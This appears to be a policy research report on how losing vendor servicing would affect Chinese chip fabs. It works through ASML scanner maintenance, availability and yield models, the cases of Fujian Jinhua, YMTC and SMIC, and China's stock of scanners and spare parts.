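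Fabs can clean these tables on their own. Cleaning by hand took up to two hours on some of Nikon's older scanners before the company introduced an automatic cleaner, according to Nikon's *NSR Maintenance Streamlined With New WT Cleaning System*. The NXT:1980Di also has one. Replacing a worn table is harder, because the fab must get a new one from the toolmaker and then recalibrate the stage.

Sensors track the stage's position, partly by reading reference marks. These marks degrade, and the machine then switches to a spare, according to an ASML design guide in Mikroniek (2023), a Dutch precision engineering magazine. Built-in spares like this would let a fab run longer without repairs.

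Position errors of even a nanometre or two matter. *The Waferstepper Challenge* (Muller, 2025) reproduces an ASML overlay budget, which divides the permitted error among the parts of the machine. The budget allows 1 nm for the interferometers, which measure position with light, and 3 nm for an alignment sensor. Temperature changes in the frame that holds the sensors also add error. With so many small sources of error, a fab whose overlay worsens could need days to find the cause.

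The immersion hood keeps water between the lens and the moving wafer. Any droplets it leaves behind dry into marks. KLA's *Broadband brightfield inspection for immersion lithography* describes how water marks, stains and particles can block the pattern between neighbouring lines. Nakano, Seki and colleagues (2009), in *Control and reduction of immersion defectivity for yield enhancement*, identified particles on incoming wafers as a major source of both defects and tool contamination, and reduced them by rinsing the wafers before exposure, which a fab can do without ASML's help. But the hood is a precision part that normally only the toolmaker supplies, and no public document gives its replacement interval.

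### Electronics and software

A scanner's control system contains dozens of networked processors and more than 35 million lines of code, according to *Photolithography Control System* (Zhang and Huang, 2024). The software can recover from some faults automatically, but others need a field engineer. Many of the processors belong to standard commercial families but sit on custom circuit boards. An engineer with a spare could replace a faulty board. Repairing one without the toolmaker's circuit diagrams would take longer, though Chinese electronics firms are well placed to learn how. Zhang and Huang work at a Chinese state research institute in Shanghai, so at least some people in China outside the fabs understand these systems in detail.

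Engineers need software after many hardware repairs, even though software itself doesn't wear out. Each scanner stores many machine constants, which are settings that correct for that machine's quirks. *Advanced overlay control in volume manufacturing* (Wiltshire, Ausschnitt and colleagues, 2011) explains that the scanner typically generates these constants by running tests on itself. After someone replaces a sensor or a wafer table, the old constants may no longer be right, and the new part is of little use until the tests have produced new ones.

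Whether a Chinese fab could run all those tests alone is one of the most important unknowns. In 2025, Asia Times quoted a pseudonymous Chinese columnist who thought that restoring a dismantled scanner would require the toolmaker's software keys. The article's main story, that a Chinese firm broke an ASML machine by taking it apart and then asked ASML for help, rests on an unverified social media post. This is weak evidence, but if the columnist is right about the keys, a fab with plenty of spare parts might still be unable to do the more difficult repairs.

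ASML's customers can do some of the maintenance themselves. According to its *Customer support* page, ASML has training centres in the Netherlands and Taiwan where it teaches customers' engineers to troubleshoot and maintain its products. It also gives customers electronic documentation and some software tools through an online portal. The page doesn't list the procedures ASML keeps for its own staff.

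### Etching, deposition and inspection tools

An etching tool removes material with plasma, a gas of charged particles. The plasma also wears away the rings, plates and liners around the wafer, so engineers have to replace them regularly. In a deposition tool, film builds up on the chamber walls as well as on the wafer, and it can flake off as particles unless someone cleans it away. How often this work is needed depends heavily on the process, and there are few published figures like those for lasers. ChinaTalk reports that these tools, like scanners, constantly need new parts.

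Fabs do much of the cleaning of etching and deposition tools themselves, and most of the parts that wear out are easier to copy than a scanner's optics or position sensors. Some are harder to copy, such as the power supplies that create the plasma and the heated plates that hold the wafer. But a fab usually has many of these tools and can often move work from a broken one to another that runs similar processes. It could also buy Chinese replacements.

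Inspection tools, like scanners, have light sources that fade and stages that lose accuracy. When an inspection tool breaks down, the scanners can keep printing, but the fab knows less about how well they are aligned. It might then not discover a problem until it tests the finished chips weeks later.

Another possible bottleneck is the track, a machine next to each scanner that gets little attention in the debate over the MATCH Act. It coats wafers with resist before exposure and bakes and develops them afterwards. In early 2023, SemiAnalysis' *The Gaps In The New China Lithography Restrictions* described this equipment as entirely Japanese. A scanner without a working track has no wafers to expose, so a servicing ban that Japan joined could idle ASML's scanners even if they were working perfectly.

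Scanners would probably be the first tools to limit output, because they are so expensive that fabs buy few spare scanners, and China can't yet replace them. In a fab that had stored no parts, lasers would be the most likely cause of scanner stoppages, because their parts wear out on a known schedule. A well-prepared fab would have stocked laser modules for that reason. Its scanners would be more likely to stop because of an unexpected failure in a sensor, stage or immersion hood that it had not stocked.

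### How longer repairs cut output

Engineers describe reliability with two averages. Mean time between failures (MTBF) is how long a tool runs before it breaks down, and mean time to repair (MTTR) is how long it then stays out of action. Together they give the tool's availability:

availability = MTBF / (MTBF + MTTR)

ASML advertises an uptime of more than 97% for the NXT:1980Di scanner. A scanner that averaged 194 hours between failures and took 6 hours to repair would have an availability of 194/200, or 97%. These hours are invented, because ASML doesn't publish the real ones. The next table keeps the 194 hours between failures and changes only the repair time. The last column assumes that scanners are the fab's bottleneck.

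| Average repair time | Availability | Fall in output |
|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 97% | – |
| 12 hours | 94% | 3% |
| 24 hours | 89% | 8% |
| 3 days | 73% | 25% |
| 1 week | 54% | 45% |

Some repairs would slow down more than others. If local engineers still fixed 19 faults out of 20 in 6 hours, but the twentieth needed a part that took three weeks to arrive, the average repair would take 31 hours and availability would fall to 86%. If one fault in five needed such a part, availability would fall to 65%. The rare, difficult repairs cause most of the downtime, so even if Alan Estevez is right that Chinese companies can handle routine servicing, a ban could still greatly reduce their output.

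*Increasing Chip Availability Through a New After-Sales Service Supply Concept at ASML* (2022) reports that by 2017 ASML's customers had become more concerned about rare but very long stoppages. ASML changed how it planned its stocks of spare parts and service tools, and the number of extremely long stoppages fell by 20% worldwide. The paper puts the benefit to the chip industry at €1.5 billion a year. If a 20% reduction is worth that much, a large increase in such stoppages would be very expensive for the fabs affected.

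A cut-off would remove the system that keeps these waits short. ASML delivers more than 99% of requested parts within 24 hours, from a worldwide inventory kept close to its customers' machines. ASML's *2025 Annual Report* also gives a reuse rate of 90% for parts returned from fabs and from its own factory. A Chinese fab would lose access to new parts and to ASML's repair system, so it would have to find someone in China to refurbish the parts it removed from its machines.

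Failures would probably also become more frequent as fabs kept worn parts in use longer. If the scanner in the example broke down twice as often, every 97 hours, and each repair took 24 hours, its availability would drop to 80%, compared with 89% at the original failure rate.

### How drift lowers yield

ASML's *Lithographic apparatus and device manufacturing method for measuring wafer parameters*, a patent with a 2010 priority date, describes how fabs limit scanner drift. They print a test pattern on monitor wafers, typically 4 to 12 a week for each scanner. Another tool measures the pattern, and software calculates how far the scanner has drifted. About once a day, the software calculates corrections to overlay and focus, which the scanner applies to later wafers.

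A fab could presumably continue this routine without the toolmaker, as long as the software and the measuring tool kept working. Simple drift would then cause little harm. But the daily correction can't fully compensate for a worn wafer table or a sensor that gives a slightly different reading each time. These faults leave errors that vary from one wafer to the next or affect only part of a wafer.

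Fabs that rely only on routine checks can miss such errors at first. *Scanner baseliner monitoring and control in high volume manufacturing* (Samudrala, Chung and colleagues, 2016) showed that comparing a scanner's results over time can reveal drift while those checks are still within their limits.

The specifications of new machines suggest how little drift is tolerable. ASML promises overlay within 1.6 nm on the NXT:1980Di if the same machine prints both layers, and within 2.5 nm if different machines do. A fab with ageing scanners could keep each wafer on one machine to get tighter overlay and protect its yield, but wafers would then have to wait whenever their machine was under repair, which would lower output.

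A fab could also move its worst scanners to layers that need less precision. ASML's best overlay error was 3 nm in 2010 and fell to 1.4 nm with the NXT:2000i, according to the Dutch technology magazine Bits&Chips. By that measure, a newer scanner that had drifted to 3 nm would be about as good as a new one from 2010. It could still print the coarser layers of an advanced chip, or whole chips of an older type. So the fab's capacity for the finest layers could shrink well before its total capacity did.

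Multi-patterned layers have the least room for error, especially when a second exposure has to place its lines between those of the first. SMIC made its 7 nm chips with self-aligned quadruple patterning, according to SemiAnalysis. This method turns each printed line into four through repeated deposition and etching, so most lines don't need a second exposure to position them. But the fab still needs more exposures to cut the lines into separate wires, and each cut has to hit the right line without damaging the ones beside it.

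An invented example shows how much a small shift can raise the failure rate. Suppose overlay errors follow a bell curve centred on zero and a feature fails if it is more than 5 nm out of place. On a scanner in good condition, 5 nm is three standard deviations, so 0.27% of features fail. If a worn wafer table shifts everything in one area of the wafer by 2 nm, the failure rate in that area rises to 3.6%.

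If each die in the area depends on three such alignments, the share that survives falls from 99% to 90%. If it depends on ten, the share falls from 97% to 69%. These numbers are only a guide because real alignments are not fully independent, but the same worn part would reduce yield much more for a chip with many multi-patterned layers than for a simple one.

Fabs can catch some of these mistakes before they etch the layer. They may measure about six wafers in every batch, or in every second batch, according to the trade publication Semiconductor Engineering. If the overlay is bad, they can strip off the resist and print the layer again. This saves the wafers but uses scanner time. A fab that repeated 10 exposures for every 100 it kept would get about 9% less output from its scanners. Errors on unmeasured wafers would go through to the finished chips.

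### Why large AI dies would suffer most

Particles, water marks and other contamination cause defects scattered across the wafer. A simple formula, based on the Poisson distribution, estimates the yield:

Y = exp(−A × D)

A is the area of the die and D is the defect density, the average number of fatal defects per square centimetre. A die has A × D fatal defects on average, and the formula gives the chance that it has none. The table shows the effect of doubling D from 0.1 to 0.2.

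| Die area | Yield at D = 0.1 | Yield at D = 0.2 | Working dies lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 cm² | 90% | 82% | 10% |
| 4 cm² | 67% | 45% | 33% |
| 6.6 cm² | 52% | 27% | 48% |
| 8.6 cm² | 42% | 18% | 58% |

The same deterioration that cuts a small-chip maker's output by a tenth would cut a large-AI-chip maker's output by about half. The 6.6 cm² row is an example of a large AI die, not a confirmed size for Huawei's current Ascend chips. The last row is the largest die a fab can print in one piece, because ASML's scanner exposes at most 26 by 33 mm at a time. Chipmakers can put several dies in one package to make a bigger chip, but each die still has its own yield.

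Actual losses could be smaller. Defects tend to cluster, which leaves more dies untouched than the formula predicts. Designers often include spare cores in AI chips, so a die with one faulty core can still be sold. Scanners also cause only some of a fab's defects. If scanners caused a quarter of the defects and began causing twice as many, D would rise from 0.1 to 0.125, and the yield of the 6.6 cm² die would fall from 52% to 44%, not 27%.

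### What only the toolmakers know

Most published figures describe machines with full vendor support. The laser makers' intervals assume the customer replaces parts on time. ASML's 97% uptime depends on next-day deliveries, and its overlay figures are specifications for a machine in good order.

ASML presumably has far better data from its own repairs on how often each part fails, how long a worn part keeps working, and how many repairs need its specialists. In the example above, availability was 86% if one fault in twenty needed a part from abroad and 65% if one in five did, and the public documents don't show which is closer to the truth. ASML also knows whether any of its calibration software would stop working without a key or a renewed licence.

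Chinese fabs have some of this information too. Their maintenance logs should show how often their scanners break down and which jobs they already do without ASML. The logs at the most advanced fabs should also cover several years of running American etching, deposition and inspection tools without any help from the toolmakers.

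## Fabs that have already lost vendor servicing

Outsiders can see which fabs survived, even though they can't read those maintenance logs. Three Chinese chipmakers have lost American toolmakers' support since 2018. Fujian Jinhua, a memory maker that was still starting up, was due to halt within about five months. YMTC and SMIC lost the same support in October 2022, and both now make more chips than they did then.

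These cases are natural experiments in losing vendor servicing, but the effects are hard to isolate because each company lost other things at the same time or found ways around the loss. The cases are good evidence about etching, deposition and inspection tools, but poor evidence about lithography, because ASML kept servicing scanners in China's advanced fabs.

### Fujian Jinhua

Local authorities in Fujian set up Jinhua in February 2016 to make DRAM. According to AnandTech's *U.S. Government Indicts Chinese DRAM Maker JHICC on Industrial Espionage*, Jinhua started building a $5.65 billion fab that July, before it had a manufacturing process. The process was to come from UMC, a Taiwanese contract chipmaker. The American memory maker Micron alleged that UMC had obtained the technology from former employees of a Micron company.

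By the autumn of 2018, Jinhua had about 1,000 staff and a pilot line that could make 5,000 usable wafers a month, according to *The Chipmaker Caught in U.S. Assault on China’s Tech Ambitions* (2018), a Bloomberg report carried by Caixin Global. Engineers from ASML and KLA were on the factory floor, advising staff on how to use the machines. Jinhua had already postponed trial production to the third quarter of 2018 and hoped to start volume production in the first half of 2019, according to I-Connect007's *Major Chinese Memory Companies Arrange Trial Production to Begin in 2H18*.

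In late October 2018, the US Commerce Department barred American companies from supplying Jinhua without a licence. Applied Materials' staff left that day, Caixin Global reports, and KLA and Lam Research recalled their engineers. ASML may have pulled back too. Within months, Jinhua gave up on making DRAM, and production was due to stop by March 2019, according to Silicon UK's *Chinese Chip Giant Fujian Jinhua To Cease DRAM Production After US Ban*. The industry association SEMI listed the project as on hold in *Dark Clouds Appear in Sunny Skies*, and McGuire says that Jinhua "nearly went out of business".

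Jinhua's shutdown five months after the ban is weak evidence for the most pessimistic forecasts about scanners. Silicon UK attributes the March date to Jinhua running out of imported materials, not to its machines breaking down. Jinhua had also lost UMC, the partner that was supposed to teach it to make memory. UMC dissolved its development team, and more than 200 of the roughly 300 engineers it had sent to Jinhua went home. With no materials and few people who understood its process, the fab would have stopped even if all its tools had been working.

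A new fab also needs its toolmakers for different work than a mature one does. Their engineers assemble each machine, run test wafers until the results match the specification, and help the customer find settings that produce working chips. A mature fab has finished most of this work. Jinhua had little of what a mature fab can rely on: settings that work, records of how each machine behaves when working properly, and staff who have watched or done many of the repairs.

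Its small size also made it more fragile. In a hypothetical pilot line with 20 kinds of machine and only one of each, if each machine is available 97% of the time, all 20 are running together just 54% of the time (0.97²⁰). If each machine's availability falls to 90%, that figure drops to 12%. A real line would do better because wafers can wait between machines. Still, a large fab with ten of each machine would lose only about 7% of its output from the same drop in availability.

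Jinhua is a better guide to what the MATCH Act could do to fabs that China has not finished building. A company that loses its toolmakers' support halfway through installation could be left with machines it can't bring into production. YMTC is a closer comparison for a fab that has been making chips for years.

### YMTC

YMTC makes NAND memory, which manufacturers improve mainly by stacking more layers of memory cells. This requires depositing many thin films and etching deep, narrow holes through them. *YMTC Aims to Become the World’s Largest NAND Manufacturer* points out that it doesn't require the most advanced lithography. Losing Lam and Applied Materials therefore hurt YMTC in its most important steps, while it needed less from ASML than SMIC did.

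YMTC was already an established producer when the cut-off came. It had been mass-producing 128-layer chips since 2021 and started on 232-layer chips in 2022, according to Caixin Global's *Chinese Memory Chipmaker YMTC Parent Files for $4.9 Billion IPO* (2026). Days after the US announced its October 2022 rules, Applied Materials, KLA and Lam were pulling out their employees or preparing to, the Taipei Times reported. ASML told only its employees in the United States to stop supporting Chinese customers while it worked out which fabs the rules covered.

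YMTC had some warning, and in the preceding weeks it tried to buy every machine and spare part it could, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chip Toolmakers Cut Off China's YMTC*. The article predicted that YMTC would "sooner or later" have to cut or stop production if its own engineers could not install and repair tools. TrendForce reports that several key American employees who had helped develop YMTC's process also resigned after the rules took effect, and that Simon Yang had stepped down as chief executive just before.

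In December 2022, Washington added YMTC to the Entity List, which names companies that need a licence to receive American goods. TrendForce's *YMTC Could Abandon Market for 3D NAND Flash by 2024* (2022) warned that the company might leave the market within about a year, partly because parts and technical support would be hard to get. According to Blocks and Files, TrendForce also cut its forecast for YMTC's 2023 output, measured in bits of memory, from 18% growth to a 7% fall. eeNews Europe's *YMTC could be out of 3D NAND by 2024, says TrendForce* reports that TrendForce expected the loss of toolmakers' support to make it harder for YMTC to raise the yield of its newest chips.

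YMTC's layoffs in its first year without vendor servicing are weak evidence that the machines it already had were failing. In early 2023, it laid off about 10% of its nearly 6,000 staff, according to one source in South China Morning Post's *Top Chinese memory chip maker YMTC*, who said the company had rated them as underperformers. Its gross margin for the year was only about 5%. But the whole memory industry was in a slump at the time, as Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Flash Maker Slashes Jobs Amid Sanctions* notes. YMTC also needed fewer people to install machines because it couldn't buy new ones.

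YMTC stayed in the market and expanded. TrendForce put its 2022 output at 105,000 wafers, presumably per month. By the second quarter of 2025 it had capacity for 140,000 a month, according to a broker's estimate in China Daily. In August 2026 Caixin Global reported capacity of about 160,000 a month, all of it in use, which is about 52% more than the 2022 figure. YMTC now ranks third in the world by NAND shipments, with a 14% share, and a new phase due to open by the end of 2026 is designed to add 100,000 wafers a month.

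Its profits are much weaker evidence of the state of its machines. The company first made a profit in 2024, and its earnings then rose sharply because AI data centres pushed up the price of memory. KrASIA's *YMTC parent seeks USD 4.9 billion Shanghai IPO on AI memory boom* cites a forecast that NAND prices will rise by more than 250% in 2026. At those prices, even a fab with mediocre yields could be very profitable.

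The older lines could also be declining even though total wafer output has grown. If the machines that made 105,000 wafers a month in 2022 now made 30% fewer, they would contribute 73,500, and newer machines would make the other 86,500. No public figure rules this out. YMTC's prospectus reports a 98% utilization rate, but a fab may stop counting a machine as capacity once it no longer works.

Two reports together give better evidence about the old machines. *Fab Whack-A-Mole* (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala, 2024) quotes Lam's finance chief, who told investors in 2024 that its NAND customer in China "went away in '23" and that Lam was selling almost nothing to Chinese NAND makers. He didn't name the customer, but it was almost certainly YMTC. TechNode's *YMTC advances homegrown chipmaking technology* (2024) reports that in September 2024 the research firm TechInsights found YMTC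 still relied on Lam and ASML for key tools. If Lam had sold YMTC hardly any new machines, the Lam machines in use must have been mostly old, and they were still running almost two years after Lam's engineers left.

YMTC's case is the clearest evidence against the one-year rule, but it does not prove that the machines ran well or that YMTC managed without outside help. Independent repair firms and unauthorised parts suppliers may have replaced some of the vendors' support, and they would also be available to other Chinese fabs after a wider cut-off.

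YMTC also had a choice of Chinese replacement tools, which a fab with failing scanners would not have. According to TechNode, AMEC, Naura and Piotech, which make etching and deposition tools, were taking over major steps in YMTC's production. The change seems to have lowered YMTC's yield. TechInsights took apart a YMTC chip with an unusually simple design and a small die, and concluded that the company had probably designed it that way to cope with lower yields from immature Chinese tools. This conclusion is inferred from the chip's design, not from measured yields.

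By September 2025, the foreign tools in YMTC's Wuhan fab were also "showing signs of age", according to TechInsights' assessment in Tom's Hardware's *China's premier memory maker YMTC struggles amid chokehold of US sanctions*. TechInsights also judged Chinese tools considerably worse than the market leaders'. Yet YMTC's capacity kept growing over the following year, and its current generation of memory has 294 layers, compared with 232 in 2022. The company plans to spend 20.8 billion yuan ($3.1 billion) from its share sale on upgrading its production lines, partly to raise yields, according to TrendForce's *YMTC Eyes Record RMB 33B STAR Market IPO Fundraising* (2026). Any growing chipmaker might do the same, so the plan doesn't show how much of the money will go toward making up for worn-out equipment.

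### SMIC's advanced fabs

SMIC is the more relevant case for AI chips, because it makes Huawei's Ascend processors and uses the demanding multi-patterning that YMTC can largely avoid. When American toolmakers left its advanced fabs in October 2022, they also ended remote support, according to McGuire. Within a year, SMIC began shipping 7 nm chips in quantity. By October 2024 it had processed tens of thousands of wafers for the main die of the Ascend 910B, according to Patel and colleagues.

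McGuire adds that SMIC South, which has China's largest 7 nm production line, expanded its capacity and improved its yields without American technology. This is harder than keeping old lines running, because SMIC's 7 nm process uses multi-patterning, which relies heavily on etching, deposition and inspection tools, and American companies are leading suppliers of all three.

SMIC's yields may still have suffered. Patel and colleagues report rumours that they were poor, especially for large dies, and say that the company's advanced fabs would not be viable without subsidies. This is compatible with McGuire's claim that yields improved, since they could have improved and remained poor. Nobody has published an estimate of what SMIC's yields would have been with American servicing, which would be needed to measure the effect of losing it.

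SMIC also lost American engineers more completely than it lost American equipment. Until late 2024, a fab on the Entity List could legally buy some Lam machines if Lam made them in Malaysia and no American took part in making, selling, installing or servicing them. Patel and colleagues, who describe this loophole, say Applied Materials and KLA used factories in Singapore in the same way. They also describe two SMIC buildings joined by an automated wafer track. One was on the Entity List, while the other could import many foreign tools for older chips. They suspect that the buildings shared equipment, but they don't prove it.

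Washington put SMIC on the Entity List in 2020, but with a permissive licensing policy, and officials kept approving equipment exports to the company, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP. In December 2024 the Biden administration extended its controls to more goods made abroad. McGuire reports that American toolmakers' sales to restricted Chinese fabs slowed over the next three months. SMIC has therefore gone without American engineers for more than four years, but the stricter limits on American hardware have applied for only two.

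Dutch and Japanese companies made up for much of the rest. McGuire writes that from 2022 to 2024, ASML and Tokyo Electron more than tripled their revenue from Chinese customers that American toolmakers could not freely supply, while their total revenue from China grew by half. Tokyo Electron's tools compete with those of Lam and Applied Materials. If an American etcher became too unreliable, SMIC could often replace it with one from Tokyo Electron, whose engineers would maintain it. If Japan went along with a version of the MATCH Act, SMIC would lose that option.

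SMIC's record shows that a capable Chinese fab can run for years without American service engineers, as long as it can still get some parts and buy substitutes. It shows much less about losing ASML, because ASML's engineers never left. The nearest thing to an interruption in October 2022 was ASML's order that its American employees stop supporting customers in China. The order may have affected support for scanner lasers, since ASML's laser subsidiary, Cymer, is based in San Diego. But ASML's staff in China and the Netherlands could continue, and there are no reports of scanners stopping because of the order.

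Patel and colleagues clearly think that Dutch and Japanese support matters more than American support. They wrote that if Washington blocked the sale and servicing of any equipment with American content, including machines from allied companies, China's existing fabs would be "severely handicapped if not inoperable within six months". That is the shortest forecast by any named analyst, and they made it more than a year before the CNAS essay appeared. They knew that SMIC had already lasted two years without American engineers, so they were not simply assuming that any tool fails when its maker leaves. But they don't explain where the six months comes from, and "severely handicapped" could describe many outcomes.

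### SMIC's maintenance problem in 2025

SMIC has publicly described one episode in which a problem during maintenance reduced its yield. On a results call on 9 May 2025, its co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, said the problem occurred during annual maintenance after the February results meeting and affected the precision of the manufacturing process. SMIC had also found that some newly installed machines did not perform well enough, which caused further swings in yield. SMM's *Direct Coverage of SMIC's Earnings Call* (2025) gives the fullest account.

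The table's first-quarter figures come from SMIC's published results (2025), and its second-quarter figures come from Alpha Spread's *Q2-2025 Earnings Call* (2025). SMIC reports wafer counts as 8-inch equivalents. The last row is calculated from the first two.

| | Q4 2024 | Q1 2025 | Q2 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $2,207 million | $2,247 million | $2,209 million |
| Wafers shipped | 1.99 million | 2.29 million | 2.39 million |
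| Utilization | 85.5% | 89.6% | 92.5% |
| Gross margin | 22.6% | 22.5% | 20.4% |
| Revenue per wafer | $1,108 | $980 | $924 |

SMIC shipped more wafers in both quarters, and its reported utilization rose. But according to SMM, the company sold affected wafers at a discount to reassure customers, so its average price fell in the second half of the first quarter. SMIC calculates utilization from the number of wafers that leave its fabs, not the number of good dies on them, so an outsider who followed only output and utilization would have missed the problem.

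The fall in revenue per wafer overstates the problem because SMIC also sold a larger share of cheaper products. The gap between SMIC's forecast and its actual revenue is a better measure. SMIC had forecast that first-quarter revenue would grow by 6–8%, but it grew by 1.8%, leaving a shortfall of about $92–137 million, or 4–6% of expected revenue. If the whole shortfall came in the second half of the quarter, SMIC lost about 8–11% of its expected revenue in those weeks.

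These figures are for the whole company, and most of its fabs probably had no problem. The affected lines must have lost a larger share of their sales. If they normally brought in a fifth of SMIC's revenue, for example, the quarter's shortfall would equal 20–29% of their sales. SMIC did not say which fab was involved. The discounts seem to have been on 12-inch wafers, which all advanced chips use, but SMIC also makes many older chips on them.

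In May, Zhao expected the effects to last another four to five months. Second-quarter revenue fell 1.7%, less than the 4–6% that SMIC had forecast. By August, some discounted 12-inch orders had returned to normal prices, according to Dolphin Research's *SMIC (Minutes)* (2025), and SMIC was forecasting growth again. The episode thus lasted roughly half a year. Part of the delay comes from how long chips take to make. A wafer damaged by the fault halfway through production might not have reached a customer until one or two months later.

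Tom's Hardware's *China's premier chipmaker SMIC faces chip yield woes* links the problem to American sanctions. It argues that SMIC's engineers have to do maintenance they aren't formally qualified to do, which makes accidents more likely. That is plausible, but SMIC never said so, and Zhao called the incident an isolated event. The article also says that SMIC's prices were stable and that lower shipments hurt its revenue, but the company's results show the opposite.

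The incident may have other explanations. "Annual maintenance" could mean work on a fab's power, water or gas supply, which has little to do with toolmakers. If the trouble was on one of SMIC's older lines, American engineers may still have been allowed to service the tools. Fabs with full vendor support have accidents too, and SMIC had been adding machines quickly. The incident came two to three months after the US tightened its controls in December 2024, but the timing could easily be a coincidence.

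Whatever the cause, the episode gives a rough idea of the damage one botched job can do. It reduced the quarterly revenue of a company with many fabs by about 5% and took around six months to fix, with ASML and Tokyo Electron still there to help. Without them, such incidents would probably happen more often and last longer. A fab that had one every year might never get its yield back to normal before the next. SMIC recovered, and Pan and Baptista of Reuters report that its utilization had reached 93.7% by the second quarter of 2026, although utilization had also looked healthy during the trouble.

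### How far the cases narrow the forecasts

The record of YMTC and SMIC makes it very unlikely that etching, deposition and inspection tools would collapse within a year. Both companies have gone more than four years without American engineers, and both have expanded. A future cut-off could do more damage if it included Japan, because the fabs would lose Tokyo Electron's machines and engineers, which helped to replace the American ones. But Chinese toolmakers are stronger in these fields than they were in 2022.

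The two cases do much less to rule out slow decline. TechInsights reported signs of age at YMTC after about three years, and nobody outside the companies knows how much yield either has lost. Everything the two have published is consistent with no loss at all, but also with an annual loss of a few percent on the older machines, because new machines would have masked it.

The largest gap in the evidence is still scanners, because there is no public record of an advanced fab losing lithography servicing for long. Jinhua may have lost ASML's help, but it had not reached volume production and was about to run out of materials anyway. No one has yet tested the forecasts that scanners would be crippled in six months, or the forecasts that Chinese engineers would keep them running for years. Scanners would probably do no better than the American tools did, since scanners are much harder to replace.

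## How large China's buffers are

How quickly China's scanners would decline depends partly on how many spare machines and parts its fabs have. The fabs own many more immersion scanners than their AI chips require, and a second-hand trade already supplies parts for them. But nobody outside the fabs knows how many spare parts the fabs have stored, and parts will probably run short before machines do. Chinese-made scanners could end the shortage as early as 2028 or as late as 2038, depending on which forecast is right and which layers the new machines have to print.

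### The scanner fleet

The most detailed count comes from the Centre for Technology & Statecraft (CTS), which wants to end all exports of immersion scanners to China. CTS estimates that 343 of these scanners reached China between 2012 and early 2026, according to WinFuture's *Großeinkauf* (2026). HardverFokusz.hu's *Kína több száz ASML-rendszert vásárolt az elmúlt években* (2026) dates the analysis to September 2026. The last row of the table and the percentages are calculated from CTS's figures.

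| Model | Scanners | Share of fleet |
|---|---|---|
| NXT:1980i | 270 | 79% |
| NXT:2050i | 22 | 6% |
| NXT:2000i | 6 | 2% |
| Other models | 45 | 13% |

The "several hundred" machines in Fedasiuk and Torres's report fit this count. They explain their method only for 2024, when ASML shipped 129 immersion scanners worldwide. They assume that China took 70% of them, or about 90. CTS also estimates about 90 for 2024, and 89 for 2025. The match is weak evidence, because both estimates probably started from ASML's published shipments, and WinFuture notes that those can't confirm the Chinese numbers. The 350 scanners in @lithos_graphein's article, which came out two months after the CTS analysis, may be the same count rounded up.

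A much larger figure of about 1,400 ASML systems in China also circulates, but it covers every kind of system, including dry scanners, which have no film of water and print coarser patterns. The CTS fleet would be about a quarter of that total, which is plausible. Immersion scanners made up 34% of the DUV machines ASML shipped in 2024, and their share was probably lower in earlier years, when Chinese fabs mostly made older types of chip.

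China's scanner fleet is young. By CTS's estimate, Chinese companies spent more than €11.6 billion in 2024 and 2025 on 179 scanners, just over half of all the scanners they have ever received. If a cut-off began in mid-2027, those machines would be at most three and a half years old. Their lenses would have most of their working life left, but their lasers would already have needed new parts.

The count has also grown since early 2026. In April, John Moolenaar, chair of the House China committee, told the secretary of state that ASML planned to begin shipping more DUV machines to China in the autumn (Bloomberg Government, *US Must Engage Dutch on Chip Tool Sales, House China Chair Warns*, 2026). The pace has probably slowed, since China's share of ASML's sales fell to roughly 16% in the first half of the year (The Straits Times, *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet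 chipmaking tools, source says*, 2026).

### Idle machines and donors

CTS doesn't know how many of the scanners are running, and some may never have been unpacked. *Китайские производители памяти CXMT и YMTC закупили у ASML литографы* (Dexter, 2026) reports that the memory makers CXMT and YMTC have bought three years' worth of ASML scanners in advance. Benchmark.pl's *Chińczycy rzucili się na sprzęt Holendrów. Chcą zrobić zapasy na 3 lata* (2026) also describes Chinese companies buying machines in bulk to build up three years' stock before the US blocks access. But the stock is presumably meant to cover three years of planned expansion, which doesn't mean that the scanners already in use could run that long without vendor help.

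Past purchases give a rough upper limit on the number of idle machines. China imported about 180 DUV machines (apparently immersion scanners) from 2021 to 2024, according to AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*. If 90 of those came in 2024, Chinese fabs bought about 30 a year before that. At that pace they would have bought 60 in 2024 and 2025 rather than 179, so they may have bought up to 120 machines before they needed them.

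The true number of idle scanners is probably well below 120, because Chinese chipmakers were expanding quickly. YMTC and SMIC both report using well over 90% of their capacity, which leaves little room for idle machines on their production lines. But those figures exclude scanners still in crates, because fabs count only installed capacity.

A fab might struggle to install a crated scanner without ASML's engineers. It could still use the scanner's lens, stages and circuit boards to repair other scanners, a practice engineers call cannibalization.

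Older fabs could provide many more donors, because advanced chips need few scanners. Fedasiuk and Torres estimate that one machine can make at most 2.4 million exposures a year in theory. They say a 7 nm wafer needs more than 80 lithography steps, and about a dozen of them take two to four exposures each. That is roughly 92 to 116 exposures per wafer. If a real scanner reaches half the theoretical maximum, a fab that makes 10,000 wafers a month needs 9 to 12 scanners, even if it uses immersion scanners for every layer.

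Huawei aims to have 1.6 million logic dies made in 2026, according to the same report. A wafer has room for about 80 dies of 6.6 cm², the size used as an example earlier. With a yield of 30%, Huawei would need about 5,500 wafers a month, which would fully occupy five or six scanners. SMIC needs more scanners than that because it also makes other advanced chips and can't keep every machine fully loaded. But even 50 scanners would be only 15% of the fleet.

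So China could in principle strip most of its immersion scanners for parts and still make AI chips. But it would make fewer of the other chips that depend on those scanners, including the DRAM that AI chips need. The scanners' owners would resist, and Beijing would have to overrule them.

Only some machines would make good donors. The 270 NXT:1980i scanners should share many parts, although ASML has sold several versions of that model. The 28 NXT:2000i and NXT:2050i machines are more precise and probably print some of the most demanding layers. If a part fits only the NXT:2000i, at most five other machines could supply it.

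### Spare parts

Chinese companies can stockpile machines quickly when they see restrictions coming. South China Morning Post's *Chinese imports ASML lithography chip making machines have surged* reported that they hurried to buy scanners before Dutch licensing rules took effect in September 2023. *Chinas soaring Dutch imports signal stockpiling of ASML kit*, which draws on Chinese customs data, reports that imports from the Netherlands rose 1,677% in July and 343% in August from a year earlier. China's share of ASML's sales rose from 8% in the first quarter of 2023 to 46% in the third.

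Nobody has published a similar estimate for spare parts. The international customs code for parts of chipmaking machines covers parts for every type of tool, as well as for equipment that makes display panels. Chipmakers' accounts usually combine spare parts with silicon, chemicals and unfinished wafers. An outsider might notice a surge in the customs or inventory figures but couldn't tell whether it came from scanner sensors or etching rings.

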